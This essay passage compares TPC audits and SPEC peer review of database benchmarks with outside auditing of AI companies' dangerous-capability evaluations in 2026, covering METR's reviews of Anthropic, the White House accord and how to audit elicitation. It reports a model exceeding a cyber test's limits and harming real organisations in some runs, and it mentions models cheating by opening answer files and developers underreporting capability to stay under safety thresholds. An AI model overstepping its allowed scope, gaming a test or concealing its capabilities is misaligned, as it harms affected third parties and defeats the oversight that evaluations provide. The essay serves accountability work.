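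Auditors work through a long checklist. In TPC-C, for example, about 1% of new orders must contain an invalid item number so that the system has to undo the transaction. The auditor checks that the share was between 0.9% and 1.1%, because a vendor could save work by including fewer. The auditor also checks that the reported number of processors matches what the operating system shows, and that any processors the vendor says it switched off didn't contribute to the result. If the test program relies on a quirk of the database, the database's maker must either have documented that behaviour publicly or send the auditor a letter describing the behaviour and the maker's continuing support for it.

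An AI auditor could use a similar list, which might include the share of tasks that ended in a refusal, the tools the model could actually call, and any help an engineer gave during a run. A developer can report these on a disclosure sheet, but readers can't verify them themselves.

The TPC publishes the auditor's letter but doesn't require a detailed report. François Raab, who signed the letter for Fujitsu's 2008 result, was also the technical editor of the TPC-C standard. He must have known the rules unusually well, but in such a small field the people who write the rules may also be paid to apply them.

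Audits are expensive. Berenson recalled that DEC once withdrew a result after the TPC clarified a technicality, because rerunning and re-auditing the test would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the tested configuration was already obsolete.

### Advertising and fines

Vendors can also mislead customers with a valid result, or advertise one that doesn't exist yet. In June 1991 the TPC adopted fair use policies that require anyone who quotes its results in publicity to be accurate, include what readers need to know and protect the integrity of the results. The council can order a company to stop making a claim, retract it or pay a fine.

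On 27 August 2009, Oracle, which was buying the computer maker Sun, began an advertising campaign with the slogan "Sun + Oracle is Faster". The advertisement, which ran in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*, compared the companies' combined technology with IBM's published TPC-C result, and Oracle promised its own figures for 14 October. IBM complained, according to CIO Australia's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*. The TPC requires such claims to rest on official results that anyone can look up, and Oracle had none. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) records that the council fined Oracle and ordered it to stop running the advertisement.

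Oracle's claim about speed turned out to be right. In November it reported 7,646,486 new orders per minute on an $18 million system, according to TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009). That was about 26% more than IBM's 6,085,166. But the full results also showed a difference that readers of the original advertisement had no way to discover. IT Market Strategy's *Oracle’s TPC Assertions Don’t Help Its Credibility* points out that Oracle used 384 processor cores and IBM only 64, so IBM's system, though 15 months older, processed almost five times as many orders per core.

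The TPC fined Oracle $10,000, less than Oracle's $15,000 annual membership fee and, according to IT Market Strategy, far less than any one of the ads cost. Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009) reports that the previous fine, against Microsoft in 2005, was $5,000. The publicity may have mattered more than the money. eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) quotes the TPC's administrator as saying that the council had penalised companies before, including Oracle, but had never announced it publicly.

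A small fine would do even less to deter a developer from weak testing. In the earlier example, a company gained about $15 million by keeping a model's score just below a safety threshold. If auditors caught half of such cases and the company kept the gain even when caught, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make weak testing unprofitable. Refusing to approve the result works better than a fine, because the company then has no valid score until it tests the model properly.

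### SPEC's peer review

SPEC asks competing vendors to check one another's results instead of using auditors. Under the policy of SPEC's Open Systems Group, a committee typically spends two weeks reviewing new results before SPEC posts them on its website. The chair assigns each result to at least one primary reviewer, who should not come from a company whose technology affected the result. Other members may examine it too.

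If the committee can't resolve a problem, it votes on whether the result breaks the rules. The default voting rule requires more than two-thirds to agree, so three of nine voters can block a finding against the tester. A tester who loses can appeal to the group's steering committee, which votes on whether to accept the result, and then to SPEC's board.

When reviewers discover a violation after publication, SPEC replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, and adds the reason at the top of the page. The tester may add a note explaining how it has fixed the problem. SPEC keeps the page so that readers can see what happened, whereas the TPC takes the result off its official list. SPEC's approach would suit AI evaluations, because a developer may already have released a model based on a score that later proves wrong.

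SPEC requires a review before publication for some of its benchmarks, but testers can publish CPU results without one. If they do, any SPEC member can request the raw files, and SPEC's 2026 rules give the tester ten working days to supply them. The files then become public. In SPEC's example, company A claims a score of 1,000, and a rival learns from the files that A used 50 chips. The rival can then advertise that it scored 999 with 25 chips.

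SPEC's fair use rules, updated in May 2026, require anyone who publicly quotes a result to give its source and retrieval date. They allow comparisons only with results from the same major version of the benchmark. A company can therefore claim the best score "as of 26 January" and doesn't have to correct the claim if a rival does better in February. An AI developer could date its comparisons in the same way, since a claim to have the strongest or safest model may be out of date within weeks.

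Peer review costs less than an audit, but it takes members' time. SPEC recommends that each voting member contribute at least 48 hours of work a month, which includes developing benchmarks as well as reviewing results. Peer review also offers less assurance than an audit. SPEC states in its disclaimer that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the results it publishes.

Reviewers can miss problems hidden inside a product, as they did with more than 2,600 results before the 2024 ruling on an optimisation in Intel's compiler. An auditor with the usual checklist might have missed the optimisation too, because it was built into a compiler that customers could buy. Reviewers may also choose not to challenge a trick that their own companies use.

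That last weakness would be serious for dangerous capability evaluations. A database vendor loses sales when a rival inflates its score, so it has a reason to object. But AI developers may all benefit from lenient tests, and a company that exposes a rival's weak elicitation invites the same scrutiny of its own elicitation. Developers would also have to show competitors transcripts of their unreleased models carrying out attacks. Independent auditors are better suited to this work, even though they cost more.

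### Who checks AI companies' evaluations

OpenAI's playbook uses "evaluation" to mean a particular test and "assessment" to mean a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. By late 2026, outsiders were doing both for leading AI companies, but the arrangements varied by project.

Government institutes run their own tests and can publish unwelcome findings. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cyber challenge with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported the incident in August, although it reflected badly on AISI's own precautions as well as on the model. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

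METR also tests models before release, sometimes with little access. In its June predeployment evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) used the same kind of remote connection that software developers use and gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It had hoped to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for that. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

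Other METR projects assess a company's own case for safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. In May, METR published a review of an Anthropic report's assessment of the risks from automated research. It released an updated review alongside the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. This is the closest example here to a successful TPC challenge, but it relied on Anthropic's cooperation.

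Two later reviews cover different sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, in which the company sets out its case that catastrophic risk from its models is low. The earlier one is by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the later one is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their terms differed considerably:

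| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment, meaning models that act on harmful goals of their own | Automated AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's powers | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
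| Conclusion | Risk probably low, but the case for it is weak | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

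Even an unused veto makes a published review less informative, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked other reviews. The November terms were better because they gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

The November review still came late. It covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, and METR thought those models might have crossed the warning threshold by then. The TPC began certifying auditors to prevent this kind of delay.

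### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay responds to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, an arrangement he compared to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

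On independence, Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The TPC's rules are looser, because they cover financial ties and consulting but not friendships. Few people can do this kind of evaluation, so a complete ban on social ties might exclude many of them. Evaluators could instead disclose each reviewer's social ties and keep reviewers with the closest ties off the project.

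The objection about authority is stronger. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and a database vendor couldn't publish a TPC result without a certified auditor's approval. Under a voluntary arrangement, an AI company can end an evaluator's access after an unfavourable finding, so an evaluator who wants to keep access has a reason to be lenient. METR's criticisms in October show that evaluators aren't always lenient, but the incentive remains.

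### Auditors by 31 December

More companies will soon have outside auditors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord's four layers of oversight include internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, describing the accord as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

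The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an external auditor to do the same, by the end of that month. There is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. The minimum standards are due by 31 January.

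The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. The TPC, by contrast, had published detailed benchmark rules by 1989, before it certified auditors' ability to apply them. Without such rules, two auditors could approve very different amounts of testing. One might confirm only that a company followed its own procedures, while another might rerun the company's cyber evaluations with a better harness.

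The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, the rules could cover several functions that AI evaluation now has only in part:

| Function | TPC | SPEC | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No financial stake beyond the audit fee | Rival vendors review results | Varies by evaluator; no common definition |
| Access | Auditor verifies the system, programs and measurements | Reviewers see the disclosed configuration and can request raw files | By agreement, from a remote connection to extensive internal data |
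| Prior approval | Required for every result | Review required before any publication for some benchmarks; for CPU results, only for SPEC's website | Some tests before release, but no general requirement for an auditor's approval |
| Challenge | Anyone can challenge; the council votes | Committee vote, with two levels of appeal | Critics can publish objections; no shared body decides |
| Sanction | Removal, retraction or fine | "NC" mark or a new test | No penalty under the accord for missing the deadline |

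Access has improved the most, as a comparison of METR's two reviews shows. A shared procedure for challenging results would probably be the cheapest addition. A government institute could receive complaints about a published evaluation, examine the confidential material and publish a short ruling. Rivals could then question a score without seeing one another's prompts or transcripts.

### Auditing elicitation

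TPC auditors mainly check whether a score is too high. When a low score lets a developer avoid safeguards, an auditor also has to check whether the score is too low. This is harder to prove because weak elicitation may leave nothing suspicious, whereas cheating often leaves evidence, such as a transcript in which the model opens the answer file. With weak elicitation, every run is genuine, but the model lacked a useful tool or enough tokens. The most convincing proof that a score is too low is a higher score from the same model.

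METR couldn't have produced its own test results for its October review, because it had only Anthropic's report to work from. A main claim of the report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though Anthropic acknowledges that these might be stronger than it believes. A reviewer can question the reasoning behind that claim from the report alone, but somebody has to run the model to find out how much a better harness would add.

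AISI and METR run models themselves, so they provide a partial check on elicitation. But AISI often uses a deliberately simple harness, and METR's June evaluation of Mythos 5 used a small set of tasks. Evaluators who rely only on OpenAI's elicitation advice may also repeat the company's oversights.

In an elicitation audit, the developer could give the auditor the harness it used, a version of the model that doesn't refuse and a set of practice tasks. The auditor's engineers would have 80 hours to improve the harness, then run the original and improved versions on new tasks. Suppose the developer reported a score of 54%, just below a threshold of 60%, and the model scores about the same on the new tasks with the original harness. If it scores 63% with the improved harness, the auditor shouldn't approve the developer's result as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve. With 100 tasks,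 though, a nine-point gain could be partly due to chance, so the auditor should repeat the runs before deciding. If the model scores only 55% with the improved harness, that supports the developer's figure, but only to the extent that the auditor's engineers are as good as the attackers of concern.

An auditor on a flat fee has little reason to keep trying to raise a model's score after many hours of work, a problem the TPC didn't have. A bonus for each extra point would encourage effort, but it would break the TPC's rule against auditors profiting from the outcome and reward tuning the harness to the test. The developer or a government could instead pay the bonus to a separate red team, and pay the auditor a flat fee to check that the red team's harness contains no answers and that its gains carry over to new tasks.

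The auditor would also need a written rule to enforce. In 1993 the auditors had no grounds to reject Oracle's results, because TPC-A's rules didn't mention benchmark specials. Unless the standards due in January set a minimum level of elicitation, an auditor could find that a developer tested a model with poor tools and a small budget, and the developer could reply, as Oracle did, that it had broken no rule.
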